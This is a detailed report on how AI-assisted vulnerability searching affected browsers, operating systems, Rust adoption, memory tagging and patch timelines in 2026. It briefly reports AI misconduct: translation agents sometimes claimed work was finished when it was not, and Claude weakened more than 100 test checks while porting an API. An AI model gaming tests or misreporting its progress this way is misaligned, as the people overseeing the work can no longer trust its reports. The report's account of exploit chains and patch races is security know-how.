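Outsiders were still finding serious flaws that Mozilla had missed. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) lists who found each flaw. Of the first 20, all rated high, Mozilla's staff found nine and outsiders found eleven. In April, outsiders had found only about a tenth of the flaws. Amy Burnett of OpenAI found six of the eleven, including five in the part of Firefox that runs scripts, which people inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed heavily for years. The first 20 entries are not a random sample, and some of the flaws may have been introduced recently. Still, if Mozilla's searches had found nearly all of the browser's serious flaws, one outside researcher should have had trouble finding six for a single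 release.

Someone had also published exploit code for two flaws in July, three months after the big search. The Hacker News' *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws* (2026) reports that one was in WebAssembly, which lets web pages run compiled code, and the other in the barrier that keeps websites apart. Mozilla knew of no attacks that used them. It rated both critical, a rating it reserves for flaws that are already public or that attackers are using, so they were not necessarily worse than flaws it rates high.

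### Chrome

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, according to its *Stronger with every update* (2026). The average rose from fewer than 47 fixes per version to 536.

Google had been using language models to improve its fuzzers since 2023. In early 2026 it built an agent system that searches all of Chrome for vulnerabilities, at first using its own Gemini models. One vulnerability it found early on had been in the browser for more than 13 years. It let an attacker who had already taken over the sandboxed process make the main browser read files on the user's computer.

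Google then gave the agents a record of Chrome's past flaws and every change made to its code. It also asked developers to write short security notes describing which data in their parts of the browser comes from untrusted sources. A second agent, which starts without the first agent's reasoning, reads these notes and criticises the first agent's findings. Google still relies on fuzzing for bugs that involve distant parts of the browser or an odd combination of operations.

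The system also sorts and repairs bugs. Checking one report used to take a person from five minutes to more than half an hour. Software now discards spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the bug, estimates its severity and sends it to the right developer. A model now drafts the fix for most vulnerabilities. One agent writes several possible fixes, another picks the best, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result.

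Google credits AI-drafted repairs with much of the increase in fixes, so some of the 1,072 fixes may be for bugs it already knew about and would otherwise have repaired more slowly.

Google also searches new code before it reaches users. Agents examine all proposed changes every 24 hours, and in May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, at least one of them critical. These figures allow a rough check on whether Google is removing flaws faster than programmers add them. Suppose new Chrome versions came out every four weeks, so that Google was fixing 536 flaws a month, and the agents stopped another 20 new ones a month. The number of flaws would then fall as long as programmers added fewer than 556 a month, which means the agents would have to catch more than about one new flaw in 28. They probably catch a larger share than that, so the number of flaws was probably falling in the summer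 of 2026. This calculation assumes that Google counts both kinds of flaw in the same way and that its fixes don't introduce many new ones.

A shrinking pool of vulnerabilities can still be large, and some of its sources are hard to control. Chrome uses more than 2,300 pieces of third-party software, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form. Google also warns that a small, unrelated change elsewhere can make harmless code dangerous, so a file untouched for ten years can acquire a new vulnerability. This weakens the idea that old code has a fixed set of flaws, and it makes the age of a flaw harder to define.

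Counts for individual updates since then don't show a trend. Security NEXT's headlines from late October include a Chrome update that fixed 52 flaws, four of them critical. That isn't necessarily a large drop from the average of about 134 fixes a week in versions 149 and 150. Google was updating Chrome weekly and testing a twice-weekly schedule, so the 52 fixes could cover a whole week or half of one. The Hacker News reported a July update with only 15 fixes, at a time when Google was fixing record numbers.

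Google runs its agents over the same code repeatedly because a model can get different results each time and newer models may find more. Google's account gives only the total number of fixes, so it doesn't show whether each search finds fewer new flaws than the last.

### Operating systems

Some of the flaws that AI found in operating systems were even older. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The flaw was in how OpenBSD handled network acknowledgements, and Sanfilippo later used it to test weaker models. It was already in the code during Ozment and Schechter's study but was not found for another two decades.

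A single old flaw shows that even a small, careful project whose main selling point is security can miss something for a very long time, but it isn't enough to tell how many other flaws there are.

In the Linux kernel, too, the Arizona State team was still finding many more flaws in August each time it improved its methods.

Apple fixed just under 300 vulnerabilities in a macOS update in late October, according to another Security NEXT headline. The figure alone doesn't show how many AI found or how many were old.

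### How AI-found flaws differ from others

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers vulnerabilities disclosed across products between January 2025 and August 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, tried to identify those that AI had discovered.

Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that half of the probable AI discoveries allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the other vulnerabilities. Remote code execution lets an attacker run their own instructions on someone else's machine over a network.

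| Google's risk rating | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Higher than medium | about 3% | about 3% |

The bottom row is 100% minus the published figures. AI-found flaws were much less likely to be trivial, but apparently no more likely to be among the most dangerous. The difference is therefore less alarming than the figure for remote code execution alone.

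Much of the difference may also come from which targets people give their agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google thinks researchers mostly use agents to examine critical infrastructure instead of scanning software broadly. A human team with the same targets might find a similar mix of vulnerabilities. Researchers would have to give people and agents the same programs to separate the effect of the searcher from that of the target.

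The number of CVEs disclosed each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that high-risk CVEs rose from 131 to 350. Google links that rise to a growing number of affected companies and to the timing of a few large batches of disclosures.

Some of the new flaws are in software that hardly existed before the AI boom. More than 1,500 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 were in AI-related products, including 782 in frameworks for connecting and directing AI agents. AI-related products accounted for only 2% or 3% of all disclosures, but they clearly show that programmers are adding flaws while searchers remove old ones.

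Only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 is known to have been used in an attack. Google saw attackers use 141 vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attackers used an average of 11 zero-days a month, up from 8 in 2025, with 22 in August. Google attributes most of the growth in attacks to N-days, which are flaws that have already been disclosed, and suggests that attackers may be using AI to study published fixes.

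Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam sees two possible reasons why zero-day attacks haven't grown faster. AI may not yet be good at discovering important new flaws, or attackers may be using it to find them and keeping quiet, which he thinks is less likely. The first reason is hard to accept because AI found hundreds of flaws in Firefox that years of testing had missed. A third possibility is that attackers don't need zero-days while so many machines lack the latest fixes.

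A flaw that AI finds for defenders can also help attackers once it becomes public. An agent made by Hacktron, the company behind the Fider tests, found that attackers could run commands on BeyondTrust's remote-access software without logging in. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were within a week. Google considers such cases an early sign, not yet an established trend.

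### Reading the counts

Public counts leave out many of the flaws AI finds. The CVE system has no standard label for AI discoveries, and cloud companies often repair flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE. For example, Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that agents at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, searched tens of millions of lines of code over ten months and produced tens of thousands of findings. Only 12 had become CVEs, and about a dozen more were being disclosed.

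A low CVE count doesn't mean that nearly all the findings were wrong, because flaws in private code usually never get a CVE. During one investigation into stolen company code, the agents found more than 100 serious flaws in two days, and Mandiant's consultants verified them. The agents do make mistakes, so the consultants try to reproduce each finding the agents mark as confirmed and discard those that fail. The number of raw findings therefore exaggerates the danger, though the number of CVEs leaves out most of the work.

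A count of fixes also doesn't show how many attacks became harder. Mozilla doesn't build exploits for the bugs it fixes, so nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws an attacker could have used. Fixing one rare sandbox escape might hinder more attacks than fixing ten bugs inside the sandbox.

The number of fixes also depends on how much effort goes into finding and fixing flaws. Mozilla's engineers worked long days in the spring, and Holley said that some executives at large technology companies expected to move thousands of engineers onto AI-assisted hardening for months. When those engineers return to their normal work, the number of fixes will probably fall even if plenty of flaws remain. Better models can raise the number even as the flaws that older models could find run out. The number of fixes could therefore rise, fall or stay level regardless of how many flaws remain.

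As of late November 2026, the records don't show that either browser is running out of flaws. Firefox's fall from its April peak and Chrome's high rate of repair are consistent with fewer remaining flaws. But the share of Firefox flaws that were serious hadn't dropped, and outsiders were still finding new ones.

Browser makers may already have the data to better estimate how many flaws remain. In the spring, outside researchers sent Google so many reports that it changed its reward programme to favour flaws its own searches had not found. This suggests that outsiders were often reporting flaws Google already knew about, as one would expect when a maker's searches become more complete. If Google or Mozilla published how often that happens, others could base an estimate on the overlap, though they would have to allow for searchers who may find the same flaws because they use the same models.

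## Field data on designs that remove or confine whole classes of flaw

We can't tell from counts of fixes how many flaws remain in Firefox or Chrome. That number matters less if the developer can redesign the software so that a whole class of flaw can't occur, or so that the damage can't spread. Adding the missing check to the photo gallery fixes one routine, while writing the gallery in a language whose compiler rejects that mistake also protects every routine added later. A sandbox around the gallery limits the harm from undiscovered mistakes.

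Android, the iPhone and the main browsers use designs like these on users' devices. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that built them, and some of it predates Mythos Preview.

### Why Rust prevents use-after-free errors

The gallery flaw is a use-after-free error, so called because the browser keeps using the picture's address after freeing the memory there. C++ doesn't limit how long a program can hold an address, so programmers have to remember every place that still uses it.

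Rust's compiler does that bookkeeping. Each value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes away. Other code can borrow the value, which means using its address temporarily, but the compiler rejects any program in which a borrowed address might outlast the value. If the drawing routine has borrowed the picture, code that deletes the picture halfway through won't compile. The programmer has to change the code, for example by letting the gallery share ownership, which keeps the picture in memory until the gallery has finished drawing it.

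Another common error is reading or writing past the end of a block of memory. Rust mostly catches this while the program runs, by checking that the position is in range and crashing the program if it isn't. This keeps the attacker out of the neighbouring memory.

Code that controls hardware or calls a C library sometimes can't satisfy these rules. Rust lets programmers mark such code as "unsafe", which switches off a few of the checks. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, according to Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

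### Android's record

Around 2019, Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages and left most of the old C and C++ code in place. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019. Google (2024) projected 36 for 2024, based on the 27 it had counted by September.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
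|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% |
| 2025 | not given | under 20% |

These figures imply that total vulnerabilities fell from about 293 in 2019 to 150 in 2024. Memory errors account for the whole fall, because all other kinds together rose from about 70 to 114. Security probably improved by more than the fall in the total, since Google finds that memory errors tend to be more severe than other flaws, easier to reach remotely, and more likely to attract attackers.

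Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, and its Rust code 0.2. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, an overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF that Google fixed before release. Earlier, in December 2022, Google (2022) knew of no memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code.

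If the five million lines of Rust were as flawed as the C++, they would contain about 5,000 of these vulnerabilities, and searchers would have had to miss all but one. One flaw is too few to give a precise rate, and people have had less time to search the Rust code because it is younger. AI searches may well find more, but they would have to find thousands for Rust's rate to match that of the C++.

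Rust doesn't seem to have slowed Google's programmers down. Their Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than their C++ changes, and they roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers, but the Rust projects may have been easier in other ways.

Memory errors fell this fast even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google attributes this to the errors being concentrated in new code, since people gradually find the ones in old code. If a flaw lasts τ years on average before someone finds it, the density of flaws in code of age t falls as exp(−t/τ). With an average of 2.5 years, which matches Android and Chrome, new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Lifetimes from a broader study of open-source software give a ratio of 3.4.

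Writing new code in Rust brings η in the earlier equation, the number of memory errors programmers add each year, close to zero. The pool of hidden flaws then shrinks at a rate of λ = 1/τ, or 0.4 a year, and after ten years less than 2% of it is left. Google concluded that it did not need to rewrite all its old code.

That conclusion looks weaker now than in 2024, because the average lifetimes come only from flaws that people had found. The 20-year-old flaw that AI found in Firefox was a use-after-free error. If such errors disappeared at Google's rate, only about one in 3,000 would last 20 years. Some are evidently so hard to find that they are likely to survive until a better tool comes along, so old C++ code needs to be searched as well as left to age. But once new code is safe, new errors will not replace the old ones that AI removes.

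### What Rust leaves behind

More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory errors. Rust's compiler checks how a program uses memory, not who should see a patient's records, so Saxe's hospital database could leak them just as easily if it were written in Rust. The 13-year-old Chrome flaw that exposed users' files also seems to have come more from misplaced trust than from a memory error. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on translating 2,653 C programs into Rust and found that some classes of vulnerability survived.

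### Converting old code

Rewriting everything by hand would take too long. AI has already made translating C into Rust cheap, but in keynote slides from early 2026, Wallach (2026) called full rewrites of old C software too expensive for now. DARPA's *TRACTOR* programme aims to automate such rewrites.

In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to convert six interpreters (programs that run other programs), each 6,000 to 23,000 lines long. The agents first removed features from the C version one by one, until the JavaScript interpreter, for example, could do little more than print "hello". They translated that minimal program into Rust and then restored the features in order, testing after each step. Other agents checked the work, because an agent would sometimes report that it had finished when it hadn't.

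Each translation cost $460 to $1,780, or between 2 and 30 cents per line, and took 28 to 90 hours, with at most 11 human interventions of about five minutes. Wang and colleagues put 20 old CVEs back into one interpreter before translating it, and the Rust version had none of the memory errors among them. Most of the translated programs typically ran 28% to 51% slower than the originals.

The translations did not always behave correctly. All six passed every test the agents could see, but only 62% to 92% of the tests the agents had never seen. A browser that handled 92% of web pages correctly would be useless, and a mistake in a permission check could be a new vulnerability.

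Anthropic met the same problem when it used Claude to move its main API, the interface through which other programs reach its models, from Python to Rust. The aim was speed, as Python is already memory-safe. Claude wrote the first version of the core in a week. *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026) reports that in April the new version passed about 98% of its tests but matched the old system on only about a quarter of real requests. Claude had weakened more than 100 of the checks in the tests while copying them. The engineers stopped relying on the tests, sent real requests to both versions and compared the results at each stage. They moved public traffic to the new version in September.

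For now it makes more sense to convert small components that handle untrusted data. Google used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library that reads GIF images, in Rust. It also used differential fuzzing, which feeds the same random inputs to the old and new programs and looks for different outputs. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version kept the original's speed, though the translation needed human oversight. Chrome already uses Rust to read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts.

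Phone modems are a harder case because they run tens of megabytes of largely proprietary code, where the phone's usual sandboxes may not help. Google's researchers had catalogued more than two dozen vulnerabilities in the Exynos modems that Pixel phones used, 18 of them severe. Jacobs reports in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* that, for the Pixel 10, Google replaced only the part that reads DNS messages, adding about 371 kilobytes of Rust and leaving the rest of the modem's C and C++ in place.

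### Memory tagging

Memory tagging protects existing C and C++ code without a rewrite. When a program allocates a block of memory, the system gives the block a secret tag and puts the same tag in the address. The processor compares the two tags on every later access, and the program crashes if they differ.

In the gallery example, the picture's memory gets a new tag when the browser reuses it. The gallery's old address still carries the old tag, so the browser crashes before it can read the attacker's data. Neighbouring blocks also have different tags, which stops a program from reading or writing past the end of one block into the next.

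Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes the most ambitious version. It is always on in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, and it covers the kernel and more than 70 processes. Apple first separates different types of data in memory, so that an attacker can't easily replace one type with another, and then uses tags to protect small blocks of the same type from each other. Apple rejected a mode in which the processor reports tag mismatches late, because an attacker could act before the report. It also worked hard to keep the tags secret, because an attacker who learns one can forge an address that matches.

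Apple's own attack team spent five years trying to break the system. They tried to rebuild exploit chains that attackers had used against real iPhones, substituting new flaws for those that no longer worked, but could not restore any of the chains. They also tried recent flaws that seemed most likely to still work. Apple concedes that some do, such as an overflow from one part of a block of memory into another part of the same block, because both parts have the same tag.

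Outsiders have since bypassed this protection on both Macs and iPhones. The security firm Calif found two flaws in macOS on 25 April 2026, and by 1 May it had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a protected Mac. Mythos Preview helped to find the flaws and build the exploit, but Calif credits human experts with getting past the new defence. On 16 October, Calif's *iPhone* (2026) announced successful attacks on the iPhone. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026) reports that the firm gained full control of an iPhone 18 Pro and kept it after a restart. An update ten days later fixed most of the flaws.

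Apple had promised only that the defence would make attacks cost much more, not that it was unbreakable. A team of specialists took about a year after the first protected iPhone came out to demonstrate an attack publicly, which gives Apple's claim some support. But the Mac exploit took less than a week, so attacks that were expensive in 2025 may not stay expensive. Tagging still reduces the number of flaws an attacker can use, but AI speeds up the search through those that remain.

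Chrome has to run on many machines without such hardware, so Google adds checks in software. A family of tools called MiraclePtr makes use-after-free errors much harder to exploit, and a related tool is meant to neutralise up to 90% of them in the main part of Chrome's graphics process. Engineers are also replacing bare memory addresses with "spans", which store a block's length along with its address so the program can check that it stays within the block. About 97% of Chrome's own code now compiles without warnings about unsafe blocks of memory. Google expects the gains from run-time checks to shrink within a few years. Each check slows the program, and heavily protected C++ still needs a sandbox.

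### How a browser separates sites and privileges

Browsers confine flaws by running as many separate processes, each with its own memory. The main process has the user's privileges and can open files. Other processes, which have very few privileges, display web pages and run their scripts. Each site gets its own process where possible. When a page needs a file that the user has chosen, its process sends a request to the main process, which checks the request and opens the file.

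An attacker who exploits the gallery flaw therefore controls only the hostile site's process, and can't read the bank page in another tab without a second flaw, perhaps in how the main process handles messages.

Firefox also isolates code within processes. A tool called RLBox confines a third-party library to its own region of memory, and the browser has to check any value it takes from that region.

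AI found flaws in both kinds of boundary. Of the 12 bug reports that Mozilla published as a sample in May, five describe flaws that let an attacker cross a boundary or help with doing so. In one, a page's process could send the main process any image to use as wallpaper. Because the main process would decode the image, an attacker who also had a flaw in the image decoder could have gained the main process's privileges. Another report describes an escape from RLBox through a gap in the checks on values copied out of the confined region. Mozilla has fixed both flaws.

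Freezing JavaScript prototypes worked much better. A prototype is a shared template from which objects inherit properties. If an attacker alters one in the main process, trusted code that uses any object based on it may misbehave. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox this way several times, so Mozilla froze the prototypes by default, which prevents anyone from altering them, instead of fixing each case separately. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI searches, they saw many attempts at this kind of escape that the frozen prototypes had blocked.

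Mozilla gives no count, and a later model might find a way around the frozen prototypes. But freezing them is a single rule that applies everywhere, whereas checks on messages between processes have to be right in hundreds of places, and AI found several that were wrong.

Google's designs follow a rule of two, under which no component should combine all three of untrusted data, an unsafe language and high privileges. Because Rust is a safe language, Google plans to run some complex new features written in it in the main process, without a sandbox. Giving up that layer of defence seems reasonable for an image decoder, where memory errors are the main danger, but less so for code that controls which files a site can read.

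### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a browser has four layers of defence, and each stops 90% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, an attack gets through all four with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

Now add a 1% chance that a single flaw defeats all four. In general, if an attack beats each of n layers with probability p, and a shared flaw exists with probability q, the chance of a break-in is

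q + (1 − q) · pⁿ.

Here that comes to 0.0101, or about 1 in 100, and nearly all of that risk comes from the shared flaw. Halving the chance of a shared flaw would therefore nearly halve the risk, while adding a fifth layer would hardly change it. In a browser, the obvious place for a shared flaw is the operating system's kernel, which keeps the processes apart. A fault in the processor could have the same effect.

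Layers can also fail together because the same attackers are good at beating all of them. If 90% of attackers are amateurs who can't get past any layer and 10% are experts who can get past them all, each layer still stops 90% of attacks, but the four together also stop only 90%. An AI model that lets amateurs work like experts would weaken every layer at once.

### Whether AI makes layers cheap to cross

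Even if the layers are fully independent, small gains against each one multiply.

| Chance of beating each layer | Chance of beating four independent layers | Same, with a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 66% | 66% |

If AI raises the chance of beating each layer from 10% to 50%, the chance of beating all four rises 625-fold.

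These numbers apply to an attack made in a single attempt, but anyone can download a browser and work on its layers one at a time until they have broken each one. The attacker's costs then add up instead of multiplying. If each link of a four-link exploit chain takes $1 million of expert work, the chain costs $4 million. If AI cuts the price of a link to $10,000, the chain costs $40,000, and a fifth layer adds only another $10,000. Vander Stoep argues that when memory errors are common enough, attackers can chain them to get past even the defences meant to stop them.

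However, a chain works only while every link works. If each link has an 80% chance of surviving a month of defenders' searches and updates, a four-link chain has a 41% chance. If better AI searches cut each link's chance to 50%, the chain's chance drops to 6%. In the October attacks on Firefox, one repair by Mozilla removed a link that several of the attacks needed. Apple reports that breaking one link often forces attackers to start again with new flaws. This may not matter to a criminal who needs access for an afternoon, but a spy who wants to watch someone for a year has to keep rebuilding the chain.

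So AI weakens layered defence when the layers only make an attack laborious. Calif's exploits and the Firefox attacks are early examples, although Calif still needed experts. Layers that make a step of the attack impossible should hold up better, because extra effort doesn't help an attacker who has no usable flaw. If AI beats three of the four layers half the time but the fourth only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of beating all four is 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 16 if it beats every layer half the time. This again assumes that no single flaw defeats them all, so the strongest layer should depend as little as possible on the same kernel, processor or library as the others.

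## Field data on patching delays and real attacks

Before a fix protects anyone, someone has to check the report, write the fix, release it and install it. An attacker may act at any of these stages, and in 2026 some acted before a fix was available.

### Checking the reports

Anthropic publishes counts for each step of its search for flaws in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had privately reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects and 97 were known to be patched. The latest update is dated 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

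| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of candidates is a poor measure of the work waiting for maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those to maintainers, partly because it lacked the capacity to report more. It sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

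Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of flaws awaiting a patch tripled. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

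In June, Schneier on Security found it weird that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and suspected "something fishy about the data". Anthropic had given three reasons: most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period, maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies, because by 2 November all the reports counted in May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches were for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have no known patch.

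Many of those reports may not need a patch. Of the flaws reported by May, 1,129 had not been independently checked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and the rest were awaiting assessment. Curl is among the programs most thoroughly searched for flaws, so reports to other projects are probably more likely to identify real problems. Someone still has to check them, and since October Anthropic has offered a scanner that leaves this work to the maintainers.

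Patrick Garrity reaches a harsher verdict in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, a separate list of individual findings, and divided them by all 37,966 candidates to get a fix rate of about half a percent. Dividing by unchecked candidates makes the rate look worse than it is. VulnCheck also benefits if customers believe that most flaws can wait, because it sells data on which vulnerabilities attackers use.

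The numbers of fixes don't match either. Between September and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes while the dashboard gained 208. Garrity's own count of 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic suggests the ledger is the one missing fixes, since software makers usually publish a CVE with a patch. His complaint that outsiders can't reconcile Anthropic's figures is still fair.

In September, Garrity also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A maintainer who relies on Claude's ratings has almost no way to decide which reports to read first.

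The delay is risky even before anyone starts on a fix, because other people were finding the same flaws while the reports were pending, and some of them may be attackers. The ledger's count of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Some of these may be flaws Claude found more than once, but 18 of the flaws listed in September already had patches before Anthropic reported them.

### Writing the fix

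Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers have already patched. In May they had patched 75 out of 530, so the average would leave out most of the slow cases.

One of the slow cases was in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. When a PHP program runs out of memory, PHP stops what it is doing and jumps to its clean-up code. If it was halfway through building a piece of data, the clean-up code treats the unfinished piece as complete. An attacker who sends the right web request can use that mistake to take control of the server.

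@IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports that a contractor noticed signs of this problem in 2024 while fixing issues that an outside audit had found. Nobody knew how to attack it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to other people's extensions. The developers tried to reach a consensus but couldn't.

Calif, the firm behind the Mac exploit, began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. Over the next five weeks, the security company Wiz and OpenAI each reported another route of attack. The PHP project made the fix its top priority but took 71 days from Calif's report to release it.

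Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Since July, they had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The PHP developers called the two-year stall an organisational failure and plan to refer hard decisions to management sooner.

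Companies that repair their own code can patch it much faster. Anthropic says that customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and that they were this fast largely because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

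Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days from January 2027. A shorter period makes sense if several searchers find the same flaw within weeks. But a 30-day limit starting on 11 August would have expired on 10 September, almost six weeks before PHP had a fix to release.

### Releasing the fix

Himanshu Anand, the analyst who was the eleventh person to report the free-shopping flaw, also used published security patches for the web framework React to build a working exploit. It took him 30 minutes with a language model's help. Skilled people used to need days for this, according to The Decoder. Anand did this as a demonstration and attacked no one, but his result agrees with the laboratory tests on Firefox and Windows fixes.

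Software makers can respond by shortening the wait between a public fix and the release that contains it. Google, for example, tested a schedule of two Chrome updates a week instead of one. To estimate the benefit, suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment between two releases.

| Time the attacker needs | Attacker finishes first, weekly releases | Attacker finishes first, twice-weekly releases |
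|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 57% | 14% |
| 12 hours | 93% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 99% | 99% |

Faster releases work well against an attacker who needs days. The fastest of the October attacks on Firefox took twelve hours, and the second weekly release hardly helps against an attacker that fast. The maker would instead have to keep the fix private until the update is ready.

A flaw is hard to keep secret when many organisations have to prepare the same fix. Linux reaches most users through distributions, which package the kernel with other software and send out their own updates. In late April the Xint Code team published Copy Fail, a kernel flaw it had found with a one-hour AI scan. A 732-byte script gave full control of nearly every Linux distribution released since 2017. Within days, Iranian attackers were exploiting the flaw to take over servers and flood other sites with traffic.

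Dirty Frag, the flaw that Hyunwoo Kim had tried to keep secret for five days, followed a week later. No distribution had a patch ready when the details came out. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours, and they began before users had a fix.

### The PHP emergency

PHP's maintainers had also planned a coordinated release, giving distributors the fixes in advance so that everyone could publish at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. The times below come mainly from the PHP Foundation's account, as reported by Mynavi News in *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). The attack figures come from Amazon and the internet company Cloudflare, as quoted by Richter (2026) in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*.

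| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers spread on forums and social media, with a wrong release time and an inflated severity score |
| 19:30 | PHP announces the release publicly and moves it forward a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its attack working, then deletes it, but copies spread |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of that day's exploits |
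| 04:00 to 14:00 | Cloudflare sees thousands of attempted attacks |
| 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software that includes the fix |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |
| By 14:45 | Cloudflare's count reaches tens of thousands |
| By 16:00 | Hundreds of thousands |
| That night, US time | Millions |

One of the first leaks was a post by a self-employed consultant who had been told there was no embargo. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports the apology and a defence from Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, who said he had talked to several other researchers first and had released the fix to everyone, not only to customers. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could reverse-engineer the corrected software to find the flaw while almost nobody else could install it.

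PHP's announcement gave administrators 18 and a half hours' notice of the update and urged them to prepare, but didn't describe the flaws or say which versions had them. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) therefore advised them to assume that any PHP installation could be affected and to list everywhere they ran PHP. Britain's cybersecurity agency advised anyone who couldn't patch to go offline. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that the Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took sites down, parts of Wikipedia went offline, and Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the site that carried its guidance.

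The advance warning to distributors did some good. Ondřej Surý, who has packaged PHP in his spare time for 20 years, had the fix ready to install because PHP's developers had involved him early. NDTV's *Meet Ondrej Sury, The Man Who Saved Internet From PHPocalypse* says website owners would otherwise have spent hours working out how to apply it.

### What the PHP attackers achieved

Amazon later found an attempted attack from 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers leaked. The target was a honeypot, a decoy computer that researchers set up to record attacks. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the details, or whether the attempts it recorded would have worked on a real server.

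Most attempts failed. Servers commonly use address space layout randomisation, which puts a program's code in a different part of memory each time it starts, so an attacker doesn't know where to find it. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes the researcher Yotam Perkal, who thought this partly explained the failures and noted that many of the public exploits were AI-written and unreliable. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* reports that the security company Sophos announced a break-in at a customer, then withdrew the claim on 22 October after finding only scans and failed attempts.

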